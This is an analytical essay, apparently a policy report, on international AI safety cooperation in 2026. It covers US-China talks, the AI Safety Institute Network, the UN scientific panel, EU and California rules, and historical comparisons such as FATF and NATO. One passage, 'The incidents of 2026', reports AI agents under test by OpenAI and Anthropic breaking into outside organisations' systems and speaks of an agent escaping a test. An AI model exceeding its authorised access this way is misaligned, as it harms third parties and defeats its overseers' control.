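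China and the United States resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries' teams had discussed AI during their economic consultations. A few days later Xi visited the White House, and the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

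Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it would take place "in November 2026". The difference in names is harmless because both texts otherwise describe the same arrangements.

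For an incident channel to be useful, the two governments have to agree on what is serious enough to report, which office receives the message and what that office does next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A line between the two countries failed in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

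### Did the November exchange take place?

It was initially unclear which meeting counted as the dialogue's first. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese authorities in charge, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later counted the September talks, led by Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent, as the first round.

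The same newspaper reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would overlap with some of the Network's work.

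Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a week earlier than planned. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems.

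It is not clear whether officials then met on 27 November. The presidents' meeting does not settle the matter, because leaders can promise cooperation without their experts exchanging anything. A short official notice would settle it. China's commerce ministry issued one for the new Board of Trade, a separate body the two governments created in 2026, confirming that officials had held their first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

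Even if the session went ahead, two rounds in three months would be a promising start but not yet a habit. The dialogue also depends on trade diplomacy, which gives it powerful sponsors because He and Bessent can reach their presidents quickly. But the trade truce between the two countries lasts only until 10 January 2027, and on 16 November the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. The Six-Party Talks had a similar weakness, since their working group on regional security stopped when the nuclear negotiations collapsed. Officials who specialise in AI testing would be better placed to keep talking through a tariff dispute, if their governments let them.

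### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for users worldwide. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

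Governments might want a habit of consulting each other about events like these. An official who learns that an agent has escaped from a test in one country has good reason to call colleagues in other countries, where companies may be running similar tests.

It is unclear whether anyone made such a call. UK AISI's account of the Network's July meeting mentions neither the intrusions nor any procedure for warning other members. But that account is about testing methods, and officials would not normally announce a confidential warning in it. Governments' cybersecurity agencies also have older contacts with each other, which would have been a natural choice for reporting a computer intrusion. The channel between the United States and China could not have helped in July, because the two governments did not announce it until September.

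The timing also limited what any of these channels could have done. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were involved until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Governments can warn each other only about what they know, and in these cases the companies had most of the evidence. Requiring companies to report quickly to their own government might therefore improve international warnings as much as a new communication channel between governments would.

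Many governments have not made such arrangements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review led from Renmin University in Beijing and the University of Cambridge, compared 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries exchange information about risks and practise their response together. The review used public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements, but its information ran to 31 August 2026, a month after the intrusions became known.

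The Network could reduce some of this uncertainty by running a drill, without waiting for another intrusion. Its members already know how to run an exercise together. One institute could report an invented incident on an ordinary working day, and the others would find out who received the message, how long it took and whether that person was allowed to act on it.

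## Has AI safety cooperation spread to other bodies and subjects?

The Network's members mostly consult one another about how to test AI models. Other bodies have also taken up advanced AI, including a UN scientific panel, regulators in Brussels and California, the OECD, and the diplomats who handle disarmament at the UN General Assembly. Several of these projects were under way before the Bletchley summit, which weakens the case for crediting the summits with all of them.

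Shared staff or reused wording would support a claim that AI safety cooperation influenced work elsewhere, while records showing that the work had a separate origin would weaken it. Even if there was influence, it may not be spillover in Schmitter's sense, because governments may discuss more subjects without giving anyone new powers, or an existing organisation may absorb a coalition's work.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

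The governments at Bletchley agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a "State of the Science" report, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*. Mila is the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) the following January. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026.

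The UN General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
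|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 |
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Authors | About 100 experts (2025 edition) | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Governments' part | 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers | They appoint the members and can question the chairs, but do not approve the text |
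| Staff | Britain's AI Security Institute | UN offices and the United Nations University |
| Policy advice | No recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

Besides the chair the two projects share, the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists at least four people who contributed to the 2025 Safety Report: Balaraman Ravindran of India, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, and Hoda Heidari, an Iranian who works at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Amandeep Singh Gill, who represented the United Nations on the Safety Report's advisory panel, now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

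Some of the ideas also spread to the United Nations. The 2025 Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may have to act on a risk before the evidence is clear, because waiting could leave them too little time. The same term and argument appear in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel produced that report within about three months of its first meeting, probably partly because some members had already written a survey of the research.

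The decision to create the panel, however, began separately. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue, and governments promised both that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the two bodies, cites the Compact and five other Assembly resolutions but does not mention Bengio's earlier report or any AI summit.

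The panel's method could also have come from elsewhere. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the panel with the UN bodies on climate change and biodiversity, which also review existing research and leave policy to governments. But those bodies take years over each assessment, and governments approve the summaries line by line or nearly so. The AI panel has to report every year and decides its own text.

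The panel resembles the Safety Report in that last respect, since the report's experts also had full discretion over the content. But Oweke's account suggests that the panel's discretion resulted from bargaining. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke does not mention the Safety Report serving as a model in those negotiations.

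The panel is therefore best classified as a case of widened scope without authority. The United Nations would probably have created something like it without Bletchley, but people from the Bletchley project are helping to run it and have brought some of their ideas. The subject has grown to include education, farming, human rights and child safety, but the panel cannot make rules on any of them.

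The panel is not a successor institution either, at least so far. The Assembly appointed its members in the same month that Bengio's team published the 2026 Safety Report, so the panel and the team now work in parallel. Governments might eventually ask why they need two regular surveys of AI research with the same chair. If Britain stopped paying for its report and the panel took over the work and the writers, the case for calling the panel a successor would be much stronger.

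### Two bodies with an uncertain future

The panel has to satisfy more governments than the Safety Report did. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. American companies build many of the most capable models, so the panel will depend partly on information from a country whose government opposed its appointment.

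Governments also worried about the panel's independence from industry. Oweke points out that four of its members have their main jobs at large American technology firms (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Their knowledge may be hard to replace, since companies do much of the leading research, but readers could reasonably ask how freely these members can criticise their employers.

The panel's nationality rules have a similar limit. No country can have more than two members, and members come from all five UN regions. But several members from developing countries, including those from Senegal, Egypt, Nigeria, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, work at universities in North America or western Europe. The panel draws members from many more countries than the summits' core group would have, but fewer of them work in those countries than the list of nationalities suggests.

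The Assembly made both bodies provisional. The panel's members serve until February 2029. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss AI policy and hear the panel's findings. The Assembly decided to hold it annually but chose locations for only two sessions. Geneva hosted the first on 6 and 7 July 2026. New York is due to host the second, in May 2027 according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

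The future of the panel and the Dialogue depends on a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution allows governments to decide then whether the two bodies should continue, but does not require them to decide. Before the review, the chairs of the New York session must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These consultations are the closest either body comes to negotiating, and their results will only feed into the review.

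Funding is another weakness. The Assembly told the secretary-general to support both bodies within existing resources and invited donations. The panel says in its report that it could not have done its work without support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The drafting staff come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on substance.

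A body can outlast a limited term, as the Financial Action Task Force did. But the task force had the G7's support and a job that governments could not easily do alone. The panel's supporters have until the review to show that governments use its findings, which will be hard after one preliminary report and one full one.

### From the Seoul commitments to law

In July 2025, fourteen months after companies made their safety commitments in Seoul, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety and security chapter has very similar requirements. A company that makes one of the most capable models must write a framework, define levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are unacceptable, and not go ahead if the model exceeds them.

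Seoul also had a legal route to influence the code, because the EU's AI Act required the officials in charge of drafting it to take account of "international approaches". Bengio was a personal link here too, since he chaired one of the working groups that wrote the safety chapter. It is therefore plausible that the code built on commitments from the summits, as Velasco and colleagues claim.

But the EU did not need the Seoul summit to have a code. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the summit. The Act required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and provided for codes of practice to explain how.

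Seoul's influence on the code's content is harder to separate from the companies' own. The governments in Seoul and the drafters in Brussels may both have been copying the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023. Any feature that appears in both the Seoul commitments and the code, but in neither of the 2023 frameworks, would be good evidence that the summit influenced the code.

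The move from promise to law changed who took part:

- Meta signed the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the code.
- xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.
- None of the three Chinese companies that had joined the Seoul commitments appeared on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act, because the code is only one way to show compliance. Under the Act, the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European officials can therefore rule on whether a company has met its obligations, which nobody could do when British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. But the Act applies only to models that companies offer in the EU.

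California's law of September 2025 has a similar connection with Seoul, which had helped to spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. The legislature noted that major developers already published these frameworks voluntarily, but found their reporting inconsistent, so it required the largest to publish them. It also required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

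But state senator Scott Wiener introduced his first AI safety bill in California in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required written safety plans. The governor vetoed it that September, and a milder bill from Wiener became the 2025 law. New York has since passed a comparable law, which takes effect in January 2027. South Korea's AI law, which includes safety duties for the largest models, came into force in January 2026 after several years of debate in parliament.

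These cases are closer to absorption than to spillover. Existing legislatures and regulators turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty for their own reasons, and the subject stayed almost the same. The European Union and California gained authority, while the summits still have no way to enforce anything. For someone who cares mainly about whether companies control severe risks, this may be a better outcome than a stronger summit series, although the laws do not cover any developer that can do without the European and American markets.

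### How the OECD took over two AI groups

The Global Partnership on AI is older than the summits. Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and 15 founding members launched it in June 2020 to connect governments with experts on subjects such as data and the future of work. The OECD hosted its secretariat in Paris from the start, and separate centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts.

In July 2024 the partnership and the OECD merged their work on AI under the partnership's name. The combined group had 44 member countries, and those outside the OECD, such as India, Brazil and Singapore, kept equal standing. This was a fairly pure case of absorption, since the OECD took over the functions and members of a smaller body it already provided staff for, without negotiating a treaty.

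The merger provides little evidence about the AI safety coalitions, because governments created the partnership more than three years before Bletchley, mostly for other purposes. It does show what the OECD can offer a group that wants to last, and the limits of that support, since the partnership does not include China either.

The G7 Hiroshima AI Process is more relevant because it dealt with advanced AI from the start. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. In the code, the G7 asks them to test their models before release, report serious incidents and publish information about what the models can do. About 50 governments later joined a "friends group" that supports the process.

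The G7 gave the OECD part of the job of checking what companies do with the voluntary code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, essentially a long questionnaire in which companies describe how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had replied by that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms.

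The OECD's reporting framework gives the Hiroshima process a staff, a routine and a public record, none of which the summit series has. It is much weaker than the Financial Action Task Force's mutual evaluations because the OECD does not verify companies' answers and companies face no penalty for not taking part.

The governments that began the process also seem to be paying it less attention. The texts that G7 leaders issued in June 2026 did not mention it. This omission is weak evidence of decline, since the host has a lot of influence over what leaders discuss and technical work can continue without their help. The number of companies that update their answers each year would be better evidence. But the case illustrates a risk when an established organisation absorbs a project. Once the organisation runs the routine work, leaders can forget about the project without having to close it,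 and a company deciding whether to fill in the questionnaire may notice that no leader is asking for it.

Both groups were absorbed. The summits can't be credited with either, because the OECD's role in the Hiroshima process came from the G7, which had acted before the Bletchley summit.

### Military AI reaches the General Assembly

The link between the REAIM summits and the United Nations is easier to document. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. Within weeks of the Seoul summit, the two governments proposed a resolution on military AI at the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it that December by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea voting against.

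The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Another resolution in late 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. Some of this might have happened without the summits, because governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and Austria had led an Assembly resolution on them in 2023.

But those discussions were about weapons that select and attack targets. REAIM also covered software that recommends targets to a commander, analyses intelligence or plans supplies, and the Dutch and South Korean resolution brought this broader subject to the Assembly. The resolution's sponsors, subject and timing all suggest that it came from REAIM, so this is the best documented of the four cases.

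The United Nations has taken up military AI and held some meetings on it, but has gained no power over anyone's armed forces. The General Assembly's resolutions on the subject do not bind its members.

Support for REAIM's texts has fallen. About 60 countries endorsed the call to action in The Hague, including the United States and China. A similar number supported the document in Seoul, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined.

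Governments may see less need for a separate declaration now that they have a larger forum. This doesn't explain why the two leading military powers in AI stayed out, since refusing a non-binding text takes a deliberate decision. The A Coruña text was also more specific than the first one, and governments may find it easier to endorse responsibility in general than a list of practices. The subject gained a place at the United Nations while the original coalition was losing its most important participants.

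The UN's work on military AI also remains separate from its scientific panel. The Assembly restricted both the panel and the Global Dialogue to civilian uses of AI in the resolution that created them. The restriction probably made consensus easier, but some dangerous abilities have both civilian and military uses. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can also break into an army's, and the panel is allowed to assess only the civilian use.

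### Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation

Two newer groups might draw attention and resources away from safety cooperation. Karlsrud and Brosig think the coalition against Boko Haram had a similar effect on the African Union.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its members want to depend less on rivals, above all China, and to protect sensitive technology. Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were early signatories, and all five also belong to the Network. India joined in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit.

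Pax Silica mostly does not deal with the safety of AI models. Its founding declaration covers who can make and buy the technology, and does not set up joint tests for dangerous abilities. It grew out of American trade and security policy, so any resemblance to the safety coalitions is coincidental. There is no sign yet that it has taken staff from the Network, but it may compete for the attention of ministers, who have limited time for AI diplomacy and may see more immediate benefits in access to chips.

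The group could also become useful for safety, although nobody has proposed this as its purpose. Its members control important steps in making advanced chips. If they agreed on minimum safety standards, they could require compliance for access to chips, and the standards would then affect outsiders much as the Financial Action Task Force's lists do. Restricting access this way would also confirm China's suspicion that safety rules are a way to hold back its industry.

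China has created the most formal of the new AI bodies. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

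China has moved unusually fast to create the new body. The few informal groups that have acquired both a treaty and a secretariat took decades on average. China could move faster because it provided the plan, the host city and much of the political effort. The treaty has 29 signatures, but the organisation is not yet operating. Countries usually have to ratify treaties at home, and the new body will need staff and a budget.

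The intergovernmental AI cooperation organization did not grow out of the AI safety summits. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres, who attended the ceremony, called it a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced that initiative in 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China took part in the summit, but its own plans already had a different emphasis, on development and a larger voice for poorer countries.

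The new organisation's aims include safety, as its members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the agreement gives no details of joint testing, incident reports or limits on dangerous models. Xi was more specific about training, promising developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The safety summits have offered these countries declarations but little practical help, so many of them may find the Chinese offer more useful.

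Accounts differ on whether the organisation competes with the United Nations. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape global governance outside the UN system. Chinese officials stress the UN Charter, and Guterres came to Shanghai to endorse the organisation, which he would be unlikely to do for an open rival. Both views could be right, since a body can respect the Charter and still take money and attention from the UN's own Dialogue.

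The Shanghai organisation has not displaced much safety cooperation so far, because China was never in the Network and the United States has not joined the new organisation. Countries that signed both the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Shanghai agreement in 2026, such as Brazil and Indonesia, will provide a better test. If they keep sending officials to the summits and the UN Dialogue, the organisation will have added a forum, but if they start sending them only to Shanghai, it will have begun to replace the others.

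## Which conditions separate the groups that lasted from those that did not?

When the Soviet Union collapsed, NATO lost the enemy it had been built to deter, and many scholars expected it to break up. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, asked why it survived. Wallander thought the common explanation, that governments keep an institution because maintaining it is easier than building a new one, was incomplete because the Warsaw Pact had also been hard to build and its members abandoned it anyway.

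Her own explanation concerns an institution's assets, which are its rules and procedures and the staff and information channels that support them. General assets are useful for many tasks, and specific assets for only one. She compares American naval bases in the western Pacific, which help only if the next problem arises nearby, with aircraft carriers, which can sail elsewhere. Members can easily redirect general assets when the first task ends, but specific assets can survive only if they happen to suit the next problem.

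NATO had both kinds. Its forces for stopping a Soviet invasion were specific, and members cut many of them, with the United States reducing its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000. But members kept the joint military command and decision-making procedures such as the "silence procedure", in which a proposal circulated by the secretary-general's office takes effect unless a government objects. NATO was unprepared for the war in Bosnia in 1992–93, but it later ran a peacekeeping force there through a headquarters that grew out of its Cold War command.

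Wallander's evidence includes interviews with 15 American officials who had worked on these changes and may have seen more continuity than an outsider would. She also considers whether American support alone explains NATO's survival. She accepts that this support was essential, but points out that the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe also expanded in the 1990s with little American help. A later dissertation, *When NATO adapts*, agrees that the alliance adapts well compared with other institutions, but finds that it can do so only for limited periods and that the changes are often modest.

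A temporary coalition has far less to reuse than NATO had after forty years. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) best fits the argument that reusable assets help a group last, because the reports that banks already filed on drug money also helped governments trace terrorist funds. Task Force Takuba is harder to fit. Its soldiers' experience of fighting together could serve other purposes, but it belonged to their national armies, which took it home. Reusable assets seem to sustain a group only when members would lose them by leaving.

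### Six conditions and eight groups

Besides reusable assets, the theories and cases suggest six conditions that might help a group last:

- **The problem recurs.** The founding task keeps producing new work.
- **Someone pays standing staff.** At least a few people work for the group between meetings.
- **An existing organisation acts as host.** It provides offices, contracts or administration.
- **National agencies have matching duties.** Each member has officials whose ordinary job includes the group's subject.
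- **The strongest members agree.** They want broadly the same thing from the group.
- **The group survives changes of government.** It continues after the leaders who founded it have left office.

| Group | Problem recurs | Standing staff | Host organisation | Matching agencies | Strongest members agree | Survived changes of government | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Met | Permanent body |
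| Contadora Group | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Rio Group |
| Tsunami Core Group | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | Unknown | No direct successor |
| Six-Party Talks | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | No successor |
| Task Force Takuba | Met | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | Not met | No successor |
| Nuclear Security Summits | Met | Not met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Unknown | Handover that partly failed |
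| AI summit series | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Still meeting |
| The Network | Met | Partly met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Met | Still working |

The marks are judgements about each historical group while it worked on its first task, and about the AI groups in December 2026. Some could reasonably be different. Takuba's mark for agreement, for example, covers only its European members, not Mali. The nuclear summits ended while President Obama was still in office, so nobody knows whether they would have survived his departure. The Network has no staff of its own, but its members pay people to do its work. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, the British institute has secured funding until 2030.

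### FATF and the Nuclear Security Summits

Leaders of powerful states started both FATF and the nuclear summits, neither rested on a treaty, and both dealt with a danger that governments have to manage indefinitely. The summits had an advantage in national agencies, since states with nuclear industries generally had regulators, while many countries had no law against money laundering when FATF began. So neither a recurring problem nor existing national agencies can explain why FATF lasted longer. FATF helped create the agencies it later relied on, much as Australia joined the Network before it had an institute.

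Unlike the summits, FATF also had paid staff and a host, the OECD. This fits only loosely with Debre and Dijkstra's finding that large secretariats help organisations survive, because FATF started with three full-time staff and the organisations they classed as large had more than 50.

The format of the nuclear summits caused problems that a secretariat might not have solved. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, written two years after the last summit, argues that bringing leaders together tied nuclear security to their other disputes. Obama's early popularity attracted pledges, but after the 2014 Ukraine crisis Russia ended its cooperation with the United States on nuclear security. Some governments also used the negotiations to demand progress on disarmament, which delayed agreement on the 2012 communiqué until days before the summit.

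The choice of which countries to invite also weakened the summits. American officials first wanted about 20 countries and ended up with 47, which was too many for an intimate discussion but still left out governments that had hoped to attend. At a ministerial meeting in December 2016, states that had not been at the last summit refused to build on its conclusions. When CSIS published its assessment, only countries that had attended the summits had signed the pledges circulated through the International Atomic Energy Agency. FATF also had non-members, but it brought them into regional bodies and could make ignoring its standards expensive.

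CSIS recommended sharing leadership more widely, citing the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia led jointly. Members later suspended that initiative because the two countries could no longer lead it together. Shared leadership may broaden support for a group, but it also makes the group vulnerable to disputes between its leaders.

The comparison suggests that paid staff and a host help a group last when combined with other conditions. FATF's staff had regular reviews to organise, and its members could put pressure on governments that did badly in them. Hiring three people for the nuclear summits would not have created either the reviews or the pressure.

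### The Contadora Group and the Six-Party Talks

Neither the Contadora Group nor the Six-Party Talks had staff or a host. Contadora still led to the Rio Group within four years, while the talks left no successor. Staff and a host are therefore not necessary for a lasting forum of consultation. A recurring problem did not keep the talks going, since North Korea's nuclear programme continued after they collapsed. Contadora's members, by contrast, started permanent consultations shortly before the Central American presidents took over the peace process.

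The groups differed more in who belonged to them. Contadora's members were mediators with similar aims, and the governments at war stayed outside. The Six-Party Talks included the main antagonists, so disputes about disarmament divided the group itself. Contadora's members could also discuss their debts whether or not the peace talks succeeded. The six governments had made their plan for regional security part of the nuclear bargain, and work on the plan stopped when the bargain did.

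This comparison therefore still supports agreement among members as a condition for lasting, with a qualification. The United States, the strongest power in the region, opposed much of what Contadora was doing, but because it was not a member, it could not end the group by leaving. Without the United States, however, the members could not settle the war themselves. In Northeast Asia, leaving out North Korea would not have been enough to create a forum, since a 2016 proposal for the other five countries to meet attracted little support.

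### The Quad before and after its lapse

The Quad's two attempts are useful to compare because much stayed the same between them. In both 2007 and 2017, the same four countries met without a secretariat or host organisation, and their foreign ministries and navies had much the same duties. These conditions therefore cannot explain why the first attempt lapsed within a year and the second has continued.

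The main change was that all four governments had become more worried about China. In 2007–08, a resignation in Tokyo and an election in Canberra were enough to end the dialogue, which Washington and New Delhi were not determined to save. It resumed in 2017 and has continued under several new leaders in Washington, Tokyo and Canberra. Surviving a change of government looks more like evidence of broad support than a separate cause of survival. Treating it as a cause is also partly circular, because any group that lasts for decades will have outlived many governments.

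Agreement can also be a circular explanation. If it means only that members want the group to continue, it explains almost nothing about why they do. Better evidence would come from outside the group, such as a national law, a budget or a policy that a government adopted before anyone asked it to stay. Even real agreement does not guarantee that a group will last. The members of the Tsunami Core Group were in agreement when they closed it, and Takuba's European members left Mali by agreement with France.

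Of the six conditions, agreement among the members best separates the groups that lasted from those that ended. Groups do not need paid staff or a host for consultation, but FATF, the only historical group that gained real authority, had both. A recurring problem and matching national agencies help, but they do not distinguish the groups that lasted.

### A group can last without spreading

Low costs, consensus decisions and the freedom to choose subjects help a group survive, but they also make it harder for the group to gain authority. The Rio Group and the revived Quad took on new subjects without gaining authority. FATF took on new subjects and gained authority, but governments had to pay for staff and accept criticism from their peers.

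Widening its subject can also help a group last while weakening its original purpose. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* accuses the 2025 summit of abandoning the caution of earlier meetings and turning to "boosterism". In October 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* had already warned that France's emphasis on innovation might be a "concerning detour" from the original mission. But the broader summits attracted many more governments, and a series limited to severe risks might have lost its hosts.

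Much of the pressure to widen the subject comes from governments. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group of participants to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A host who needs many governments to sign a text will therefore be tempted to talk less about safety.

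A group can take on a new subject without weakening its work on the old one, as FATF did when it added terrorist financing to money laundering, since both used the same bank reports. Wallander's idea of reusable assets suggests a similar test for AI groups, which is whether work on a new subject can use what members already have. If members of the Network move from testing chatbots to testing agents, they can still use their experience of running a joint exercise. A summit session on skills or energy makes little use of what governments have learned about testing models.

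*The AI Summit Series*, by Velasco and colleagues, proposes that the summits concentrate mainly on advanced AI and align their agenda closely with the work of the safety institutes. It attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly to its clearly defined scope. But the Protocol was a binding treaty, and a clear scope without obligations might achieve much less.

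### Fast technology, few companies and two rivals

The historical groups worked on problems that changed more slowly than AI does. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow five- to sixteenfold in the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that an international body would struggle to keep its standards up to date.

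This makes the difference between general and specific assets more important. A set of test questions for one generation of models soon becomes obsolete, but a procedure for designing tests and checking results may last longer. The Network's shift from running joint tests to writing guidance is more encouraging from this point of view.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) compares AI safety with nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, where institutions built trust through decades of practice and learned from failures. He argues that AI could cause severe harm too quickly for governments to learn this way, and that AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor accidents or outbreaks. He proposes a registry in which companies and public agencies would record in advance what they would do in particular emergencies.

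The decades may not always be necessary, since FATF was monitoring its members about two years after it began. But it had the G7's backing, and its members had legal power over the banks. Mengesha also asks governments to prepare before a disaster, when they have the least political reason to do so, but all six historical groups formed in response to a danger or conflict that governments had already recognised.

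The concentration of the AI industry could make cooperation easier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that governments could focus on the five to ten largest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. This advantage depends on the most capable models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power, as Belfield acknowledges.

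Concentration also leaves much of the knowledge with private companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that an international safety project might struggle to get enough access to models. The American member of the Network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

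In June 2026, an American executive order created a separate, voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and gives the centre's parent body only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether this access will connect with the centre's own testing. If it does not, foreign institutes could keep their American partner while the most important information goes to agencies they do not work with.

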